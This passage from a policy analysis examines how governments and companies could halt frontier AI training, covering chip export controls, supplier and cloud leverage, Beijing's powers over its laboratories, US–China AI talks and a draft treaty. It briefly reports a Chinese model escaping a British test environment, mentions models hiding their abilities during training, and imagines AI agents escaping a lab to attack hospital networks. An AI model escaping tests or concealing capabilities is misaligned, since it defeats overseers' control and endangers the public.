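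Adding the median estimate to China's 1.2 million lawful H100-equivalents gives a national total of about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using. The Chinese total excludes compute rented abroad, which could be substantial.

Chinese factories are not close to matching Nvidia's output. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and its most powerful chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI. Memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's new data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

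The Cairo Review essay cites DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 as evidence that the controls had failed to stop Chinese progress. Chinese developers have kept producing strong models, which 80,000 Hours estimates are about six months behind the best American ones. But that gap doesn't show how close they would be with ten times the compute. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has argued that DeepSeek would be a closer competitor if it had as many chips as it wanted. Clark has a commercial interest in making this claim, but it is consistent with how much American companies spend on chips.

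The essay also argues, more convincingly, that the controls have made it harder to agree on safety rules with China, whose participation any worldwide rules would need. China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. A government that uses chips to get ahead of a rival may find it harder to persuade that rival to accept a mutual limit.

Export controls also don't restrain training in the United States, because Nvidia needs no export licence to sell chips to a data centre in Texas. Since most AI chips come from Taiwan, a president might try to ration them through import law instead. The 25% tariff already restricts imports, but Trump exempted chips meant for American use.

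### Whether The Hague or Taipei could act alone

The Dutch government could refuse ASML permission to ship EUV machines to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, as it already does for China. This would affect every developer that relies on TSMC, but slowly, because TSMC would keep making chips with the machines it has and only its expansion would suffer at first. Withholding spare parts and ASML's service engineers would have an effect sooner.

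The United States could retaliate much faster. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013, and American export law covers shipments from that factory. The Netherlands also relies on the United States, through NATO, for its defence.

The Dutch government has little reason to stop ASML from selling its best product. ASML would have to turn away TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel. In 2024 the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven so that ASML would keep growing there. A minister who then blocked those sales would have to explain the decision to ASML's employees and suppliers, and to the other EU governments.

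Taiwan could act much faster. If its government ordered TSMC to stop delivering AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon would run out within months. Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips, but they would need years to replace TSMC's volume. The US government could still give orders to TSMC's factories in Arizona, but most of the company's advanced production is in Taiwan.

Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help if China attacks. Customers in North America provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024. If Taiwan's government cut off these customers to slow AI, it would endanger the country's security and its largest company. Many Taiwanese firms also profit from AI. When Taiwan has restricted chip exports, it has done so in line with US policy. In 2025 it put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own control list.

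South Korea has similar power over memory chips and is similarly exposed to American pressure, since it depends on American troops and sells much of its high-bandwidth memory to Nvidia.

China could also interrupt TSMC's deliveries by blockading or attacking Taiwan. The Cairo Review essay warns that Beijing might move against the island if it believed American companies were close to AI that matches human abilities in all areas. China would suffer heavily from the disruption, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

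### A cloud company that cuts off a tenant

Nvidia and the cloud companies could put pressure on a particular developer without any government's help, but Nvidia has less leverage than the cloud companies. Google relies mainly on its own TPUs. Broadcom, which helps make them, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google and Amazon, which both have their own chips. A boycott by Nvidia would mainly hurt OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, and only gradually, because they would keep the chips they had.

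A cloud company can cut off a developer's access to chips it is already using. If Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave closed OpenAI's accounts, its training and most of its products would stop the same day. This would bind OpenAI more firmly than any power described so far, and the companies would not need a licence, a vote or a court order to do it.

In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, over violent posts. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host. A frontier developer would find it much harder to switch hosts, because it would need the computing power of more than a million Nvidia H100 chips, and few companies have that much to spare.

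This method works only on developers that rent their computing power. Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of what their developers use, so no landlord could cut them off. Anthropic and OpenAI have spread their business over several suppliers, and Anthropic now rents from SpaceX too. If Amazon acted alone, Anthropic would lose months of progress but could continue training elsewhere. To stop it completely, Amazon, Google and SpaceX would have to act together, which a judge might see as an illegal boycott.

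Cloud companies also have strong reasons to keep these developers as customers. OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so cutting these developers off would lose the cloud companies revenue and reduce the value of their investments. They could owe enormous damages for breaking their long contracts. Google might benefit from weakening Anthropic as a competitor, but that motive would make the cutoff look worse in court.

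Governments find cloud companies more useful as enforcers. November's rule already makes data centres abroad check who their customers are and limit what they rent to Chinese companies. Congress could require similar checks at home and tell cloud companies to refuse any unlicensed training run. It would then have to impose the same limit directly on Google, Meta and SpaceX. Countries that host data centres could do this on their own territory, but a developer could usually move the work to the United States, which has 72% of AI compute.

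### The comparison with nuclear suppliers

Belfield compares chips with nuclear technology. A few dozen governments coordinate controls on nuclear exports through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each sensitive item on the group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. All the crucial chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so controlling chip exports would require agreement among far fewer governments.

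This is right about manufacturing. With 59 makers of a valve, a determined buyer needs only one that will sell, but nobody can buy an EUV machine if ASML refuses. Washington also has only one company to pressure. But the nuclear suppliers mostly wanted to keep dangerous technology away from other countries. To slow frontier AI, the chip suppliers would have to deny chips to the United States, their largest customer and most important ally.

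Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import advanced chips only if inspectors had certified their regulation of frontier AI. He suggests starting with a register of who owns the chips, based on reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. All but TSMC are American, so the register would be easy to set up with Washington's support, but other governments acting without it would have only TSMC's records.

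Chips would also keep working after deliveries stopped. Belfield argues that a country can't get round a ban by stockpiling chips, because they become outdated within a few years. That holds when its rivals can still get new ones, but if deliveries stopped everywhere, nobody's chips would fall behind anyone else's. The computing power of new AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at a similar rate, a year without deliveries would leave the world with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. Developers would continue training on the existing chips and could outbid other users for a larger share of them.

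Limits built into the chips could overcome this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that work only while they hold a valid licence, or that block any calculation above a set size. Whoever issued the licences could then stop a training run by not renewing them, long after the chips had been sold. The proposal would not affect the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025. Nvidia, Google and the other American designers would also have to build the locks into their new chips, and they have no commercial reason to do so unless their government requires the locks or their customers ask for them.

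## The Chinese government and its AI developers

American chip controls can slow the seven Chinese frontier developers, but only their own government can order them to stop. It can pressure a company in many ways, and in 2026 it discussed with several developers whether they should keep releasing their best models to the world. There is no public sign that it has asked any of them to slow down for safety reasons.

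### How Beijing directs a company

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content. A company must register a generative AI service with the CAC before offering it to the public, and the developer of the underlying model must pass a security assessment. In 2024 the CAC sent auditors to ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and the start-up 01.AI to check that their models reflected core socialist values, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*. The auditors also examined training data.

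In effect this is a licence, but a company needs it only when it offers the model to the public. An early draft of the rules would have required all training data to comply with the government's information controls. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) says this would have set Chinese companies back by months. The final version, from July 2023, covered only systems whose output the general public can see, so it doesn't apply to a model that stays inside a laboratory. The EU's AI Act has much the same gap. Mint's *China is worried AI threatens party rule* says officials formalised rules in November 2025 on filtering politically sensitive material out of chatbots' training data. Those rules affect what a model learns but don't limit how capable it can become.

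The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, can review deals on security grounds. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a company that makes AI agents. The NDRC led a security review, and in April 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase, even though Manus had moved from China to Singapore before the deal.

Beijing also decides which foreign chips its companies may buy. The Nvidia H200s that it held back in Hong Kong in 2026 would have increased the compute in China at the end of 2025 by nearly a third. This power has restricted training more directly than any other the government has. Officials presumably used it to reduce dependence on Nvidia, since they had told companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary. But blocking the chips shows that they will hold back their own developers when another goal matters more to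 them.

The Communist Party also has a presence inside the companies. Its constitution requires a branch wherever at least three party members work. In April 2018 regulators shut down ByteDance's popular joke-sharing app. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen the party's work in the company and build official values into its technology. The secretary of ByteDance's party committee was also the company's editor-in-chief, so the party already had a senior insider to see that this happened. No public evidence shows a party committee deciding what models a company trains.

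Even a tiny state shareholding can bring influence. In 2021, state-backed investors bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats, which went to a former CAC official. A state fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Z.ai has taken larger investments from companies owned by Chinese cities, but these look more like industrial policy than a way to control its research.

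Travel limits keep researchers and their knowledge in China. DeepSeek employees who work on models have had to surrender their passports, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. It is unclear whether the company or the government ordered this. Provincial officials were also screening investors before those investors could meet DeepSeek's managers. In early 2025 the authorities began warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travelling to the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder.

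### What officials discussed with the laboratories in 2026

The government has sent officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, according to Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. They don't say when this happened, cite a source or name the laboratories.

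Reuters had published a more detailed account in July, which differs on some points and which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). It relies on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions, who said the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that NDRC officials had attended. It did not mention the CAC or describe visits to laboratories. The ministry, the NDRC and the three companies did not respond to Reuters' questions. The Wall Street Journal reported similar talks that week, according to the Hong Kong news site Sing Tao Headline.

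It is therefore very likely that officials and developers discussed limits on release, and fairly likely that the NDRC took part. The CAC's involvement is less certain, although it would be odd to leave out the agency that already clears public models. The closest thing to official confirmation came on 22 October from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. It said that government departments had been consulting companies and research institutions about new export rules since the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

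Reuters reported that the meetings covered limits on both closed and open models, though the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The Wall Street Journal described a stricter review before release. If reviewers found sensitive technology in a model, the laboratory would have to delay publishing it and deny access to certain users, including foreign companies.

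Officials worried that a rival or a criminal would use Chinese models against China in cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. They also worried about trade secrets, because Western laboratories had already adopted a Chinese technique for using compute more efficiently. Officials could address both worries without slowing training, and a government anxious about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos might well want its own developers to train faster. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, has said that China needs to develop its own Mythos.

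### The October export rules

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a model that meets any of three tests:

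1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, training efficiency or even safety.

No released Chinese model was thought to have met the first test by 20 October, and only four had met the second. Developers could also stay just under 2 trillion parameters by changing a model's design. The third test is much vaguer and gives officials the most discretion, because testing firms rank models differently and a fairly small model might reach the top ten in one firm's ranking.

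The draft would also ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The ministry opened the draft to comments for a month, but required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and received permission to publish models and license them abroad. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that exports involving open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences.

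Beijing wants to control the model itself rather than access to it, so foreign customers could keep using a controlled model on its developer's servers. Lutnick's June letter would have counted that use as an export. Beijing's distinction is sensible, since a developer can cut off a customer who misuses its service but cannot recall published weights.

Like the American letter, the draft does not restrict training. It exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk points out gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The draft may therefore have sped up some releases.

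Several developers have become more careful. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.ai has worked with Concordia AI, a safety research group, on a scheme that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Z.ai could publish a green model in full, would release a yellow one in stages or only through its own servers, and would hold back a red one until it had reviewed the risks.

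These changes fit what officials reportedly wanted, but nobody has produced an order requiring them. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, written in July, notes that Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Z.ai carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared. Companies often comply early with rules they expect, and they also dislike having their products named in reports about hackers.

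### Who decides

The bodies below share responsibility for AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes most of their roles and calls the system "fragmented by design".

| Body | Responsibility | A recent use of it on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Online content, algorithms and data | Audited four developers' models in 2024 |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, investment and data centres | Ordered Meta to give up Manus in April 2026 |
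| Ministry of Commerce | Exports and technology transfer | Proposed the October export rules |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Issued a policy on AI agents with the CAC and NDRC in May 2026 |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation | Proposed the October export rules with the Ministry of Commerce |
| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Intelligence, cybercrime and network security | State security minister warned about American models in September 2026 |

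Xi Jinping, the party leader, outranks them all. After him, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang probably matter most. Both sit with him on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body. Cai is Xi's chief of staff and sits on the party commission that supervises the CAC, so the CAC's warnings about AI are likely to reach Xi quickly. Ding oversees economic planning and science policy, which gives him more reason to care about growth. Vice Premier He Lifeng runs the trade talks with the United States and still has allies in the NDRC.

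Asia Society thinks Xi has deliberately divided AI policy among these men so that none of them controls it. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the CAC, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. He can block a chatbot for what it says about Xi, but he would need support from higher up to halt a training programme that Ding's side of the government relied on.

### Whether Beijing can stop a laboratory at will

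Past campaigns against technology companies suggest that the Chinese government can bind its AI developers. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest share sale in history. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered app stores to remove Didi, a ride-hailing company that had just listed in New York, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. Neither company had much chance of winning in court, and no opposition party could defend them.

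Employees would also have less power to resist Beijing than they had against OpenAI's board in 2023. Researchers at a Chinese laboratory could not threaten to leave together for a competitor if the government had halted it too, and some would need their passports back to leave the country. Tech Policy Press argues that the CAC could easily adapt its content reviews to restrict models for safety reasons. Transpacifica concludes that the government already has the power to limit open releases but has not been worried enough to use it.

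Lee and Hedlin agree that Beijing has broad authority but doubt it could use this authority well. Some agencies lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's strongest models, inspect its internal records or order changes. The China AI Safety and Development Association links several of these institutes, but Asia Society notes that it does not test models itself.

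China has no single government body like the AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department. Even that centre has a budget of only about $15 million a year, a sixth of its British counterpart's. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities have begun building their own benchmark. It would help them compare finished models, but someone would still have to monitor training.

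Both views can be right, because a complete halt takes far less expertise than a partial one. Police can close a data centre without understanding what it computes. But if Beijing told Moonshot to stop any training run whose model could break into well-defended networks, officials would have to test the model repeatedly during training and check that it was not hiding its abilities. They would also have to monitor training runs abroad, because Moonshot prefers to rent computing power from overseas providers. The CAC's experience of checking chatbots for political errors would help them little.

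Divided responsibility is a bigger problem before a decision than after it. If Xi ordered a halt, the ministries would probably comply, as they did over Ant. Until then, each can tell him something different about the danger. The NDRC might warn of lost investment and the security services of American hacking, and no technical agency has the standing to settle the argument.

### Growth, rivalry and open weights

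*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has swung between promoting growth and asserting control since 2017. China's leaders loosen the rules to help companies catch up when they think the country is technologically weak, and tighten them when they think it is strong. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made them more confident, which would normally lead to tighter rules, but the economy was struggling, which would normally lead to looser ones.

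In its recent announcements, the government has tried to satisfy both. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering models from development through use. The Chinese news site Phoenix reports that he also promised transition periods to ease the burden on companies, and "sandboxes" in which they can experiment under looser rules.

Open-weight models have given China influence that it would be reluctant to lose. Chinese models made up 17.1% of worldwide downloads of open models over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones, according to a count that Phoenix cites. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, boasted in August that American companies on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, had used Chinese open models for more than 30% of their tokens every week since February. The newspaper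 accepted that Washington needed to control AI, but said it should target its own companies' closed models.

Developers have commercial reasons to agree. Publishing weights wins them users who might never pay a little-known Chinese company for access to a closed model. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that a DeepSeek engineer rejected Amodei's call for pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. No letter like the American employees' has come out of the Chinese laboratories, although signing one there would be much riskier.

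The government has an economic reason to want fewer projects. In August 2025 another NDRC official said the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI, Asianet Newsable reported. Merging several laboratories would save chips and staff, and leave the government with fewer companies to supervise. But it might also produce one much stronger developer.

### Losing control and slowing down

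The party's oldest worry about AI is that chatbots will lead people to question its rule. According to Mint, officials said they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in a three-month campaign in 2025. The national emergency plan now lists AI alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "unprecedented risks".

Officials increasingly discuss the danger that AI will escape human control. In a policy on agents issued in May, three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China has also begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier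 models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. The problem was no longer limited to American models, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a British government test environment in August.

The two fears could reinforce each other, since the party can't control a model that its own developer can't control. For now, Chinese officials mostly treat loss of control as an engineering problem that companies can solve with standards and testing while they continue to develop AI.

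Chinese officials and state media have been hostile to American calls for a slowdown. After Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper China Daily described the appeals by Amodei, Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Their suspicion is understandable, because Amodei's essay also asked for tighter chip controls on China.

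Chinese developers did not slow down either. Ten of them released 16 new models in September, by a Nikkei count in Taiwan's United Daily News. Many were small, cheap models, so the count is weak evidence of progress at the frontier. Alibaba provided better evidence on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, when it said it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times as many as its flagship had at the time. American restrictions have delayed the next flagship models from Z.ai and could delay Moonshot's, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). There are no reports, however, of Beijing delaying either company's training on safety grounds.

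Beijing rejected a plan that American companies had written without it, and it might respond differently to one it had helped write. China Daily complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". In November, Wang Ruomeng asked other countries to coordinate with China on disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to risks, and said that no country could deal with AI safety alone.

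## The Trump–Xi talks and the terms of a binding agreement

The US and Chinese governments together have authority over all twelve frontier developers, so an agreement between them could bind them all. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other about accidents, but neither promised to limit what companies train.

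### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two countries had tried an AI dialogue before. According to Fudan University, their presidents agreed on one in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. It went badly, partly because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion strayed into politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

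Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. But on 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as Malay Mail (2026) reported.

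Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the first text from both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November. The two countries would also set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry listed both the dialogue and the channel among eight results of the visit. It said only that it "respects the US side's wording" on the new name, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports. It also said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse.

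They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated the point about human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

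| What they agreed | Source of the commitment | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|
| A government dialogue on AI | Both governments' September statements | Bessent said in November that it had begun; unclear whether a separate November session took place |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments' September statements | Still being set up in November |
| AI under human control | China's September and November statements | A principle with no steps attached |
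| A human involved in major military action | Bessent's interview | Neither government has explained how it would work |

Bessent's progress report comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The "next exchange" may have meant the Shenzhen meeting itself, as The Korea Times suggested in September. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that details of the military understanding are missing. The presidents also agreed in September to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

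### Why none of it binds

None of these commitments limits compute or capabilities, so a developer in either country could carry out its entire training plan without breaking any of them. Neither government can inspect the other's laboratories or punish it for breaking a commitment.

War on the Rocks (2026) therefore compares the September agreement to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 1987 they agreed to open centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber crises, and on 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used that link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped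 sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose a swarm of AI agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into American hospital networks. If Chinese officials called within the hour, Washington would have some reason to believe it was an accident and to hold off retaliating. But the call would not oblige Beijing to stop the laboratory's next training run.

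The White House has also not defined what counts as an incident for the channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and nobody has specified what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Federal officials may not learn of an accident in time to use the channel, because so far only state laws require American developers to report one.

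Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is the most promising part of the dialogue. If engineers agreed on how to measure a model's hacking ability, they would solve one of the problems a later treaty would face. The administration does not want to go as far as a treaty. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". As Xi's visit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also rejected more openness between the two countries, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

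### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Barnett's paper, has also drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would use much the same tools as Barnett's plan to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely. The draft has four main parts.

The first is a compute threshold. Countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, which only require companies that cross it to follow extra rules. Kimi K2's base model, from 2025, took about three times as much compute to train as the treaty would allow.

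The second is control of the chips. Anyone with a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to move it to a monitored site. The limit is very low for a world with about 20 million H100-equivalents because small clusters could be secretly linked. At 40% of full speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it is nearly harmless by itself. Sixty such clusters linked together could get there in about a month, if the connections were good enough. The draft therefore also has governments track chips from the factory onwards.

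The third part is inspection by a joint technical body, which would check what the chips at the monitored sites were doing and could demand to visit other places when it suspected a violation. Governments would contribute intelligence and protect whistleblowers. To protect the threshold, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. Inspectors would find this restriction much harder to police, because a researcher can start work on a new idea with very few chips and without the power lines and cooling that a data centre needs.

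The fourth part deals with violators and with countries that refuse to join. Members would deny them chips and impose sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack a dangerous project. That threat might deter a small country, but nobody could safely carry it out against a state with a large nuclear arsenal. For that reason alone, the United States and China would both have to join.

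The institute's researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The treaty would also burden the United States more than China, because most of the compute is in the United States. Most of the inspections would happen there, and Chinese inspectors would be checking buildings full of American trade secrets. Trump's remark about not opening up was a response to something much less intrusive.

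### Who would have to sign

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition. According to a July 2026 paper on exit terms for such an agreement, more countries should sign, and the signatures of the NATO members and China are necessary.

A list based on NATO has the advantage of including the Netherlands, and therefore ASML, as well as Britain, where Google DeepMind is based. But it leaves out the other main chip suppliers, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and brings in more than two dozen governments that have no frontier developer and no chokepoint. If each had to ratify before the agreement took effect, any of them could block it. Turkey and Hungary used the same power to delay Sweden's membership of NATO for almost two years.

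A smaller agreement, between only the United States and China, could still cover chip suppliers in other countries. American export rules already apply to much of what TSMC and ASML sell, so Washington could enforce the agreement through those rules while its allies joined later. The minimum coalition would then be two governments, with the Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese governments in supporting roles.

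Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated the island as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency solved a similar problem decades ago. China is a member of the agency, which does not recognise Taiwan but inspects its reactors under an agreement that also involves the United States. Inspectors could count the chips leaving TSMC's factories under a similar agreement.

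### Getting an agreement through Washington

A president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it, so the Democrats would again need Republican votes. Senators have approved intrusive arms control before. In 1997 they voted 74 to 26 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. But two years later they rejected a treaty Bill Clinton had signed to ban nuclear tests.

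An executive agreement doesn't need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty does. The president makes the commitment on his own authority or with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses. Congress approved the first agreement limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles by ordinary majorities in 1972. A president acting alone can move much faster, but the next president can end the agreement just as quickly. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on his own authority. Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

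Even a treaty gives only limited protection against a change of mind. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice and without a Senate vote. The main advantage of a treaty is political, since a president who has persuaded two-thirds of the Senate has probably also persuaded many of the people who would otherwise urge his successor to withdraw.

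Neither kind of agreement would necessarily bind a company. American courts often treat a treaty as a promise between governments that Congress still has to turn into law, and an executive agreement cannot give a president domestic powers he lacks. If Trump promised Xi to cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, he would still have to rely on existing statutes, which may not authorize the cap. He would need an act of Congress, so the committee chairs and the 60-vote rule in the Senate would matter as much as the negotiators.

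The political scientist Robert Putnam described this predicament in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He saw negotiation as a game on two levels. Leaders bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each has to win approval from people at home who can reject the deal. Putnam called the set of deals those people would accept a "win-set". Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

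Suppose the two sides were negotiating only over how long a lead American developers would keep over Chinese ones. If the Senate would accept only a lead of at least six months, and the Chinese leadership only a lead of four months or less, no deal would satisfy both, however well the negotiators got on. The negotiators could make a deal possible by adding something else that Beijing wanted, such as lower tariffs. A frightening accident could also allow a deal, by making both sides care less about the lead.

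A small win-set is also useful in bargaining. Trump can tell Xi that Congress would never accept a concession, and it helps him if this is true. But a small win-set also increases the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, when a leader makes a promise sincerely but cannot get it approved. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries such as China from limits. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway and never submitted it to the Senate.

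The midterm elections changed the range of agreements that could win approval in the United States, but the overall effect is hard to judge. An economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he has promised. That is probably true of chip sales to China, which many Democrats oppose, but it may not be true of limits on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and a party with members like her might approve a treaty that Republicans alone would reject.

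Xi has fewer people to satisfy. The standing committee of China's legislature ratifies treaties, but it does not defy the party leadership. The people he has to satisfy at home are mainly in the ministries and the security services, along with the officials responsible for growth. They can't vote down an agreement, but they can persuade him not to make one. They argue in private, which makes it harder for American negotiators to find out what they would accept.

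### How far behind China is

The United States would not need a binding agreement with China if it could slow down alone and stay ahead. A ChinaTalk article makes the most detailed case that this is possible. It estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

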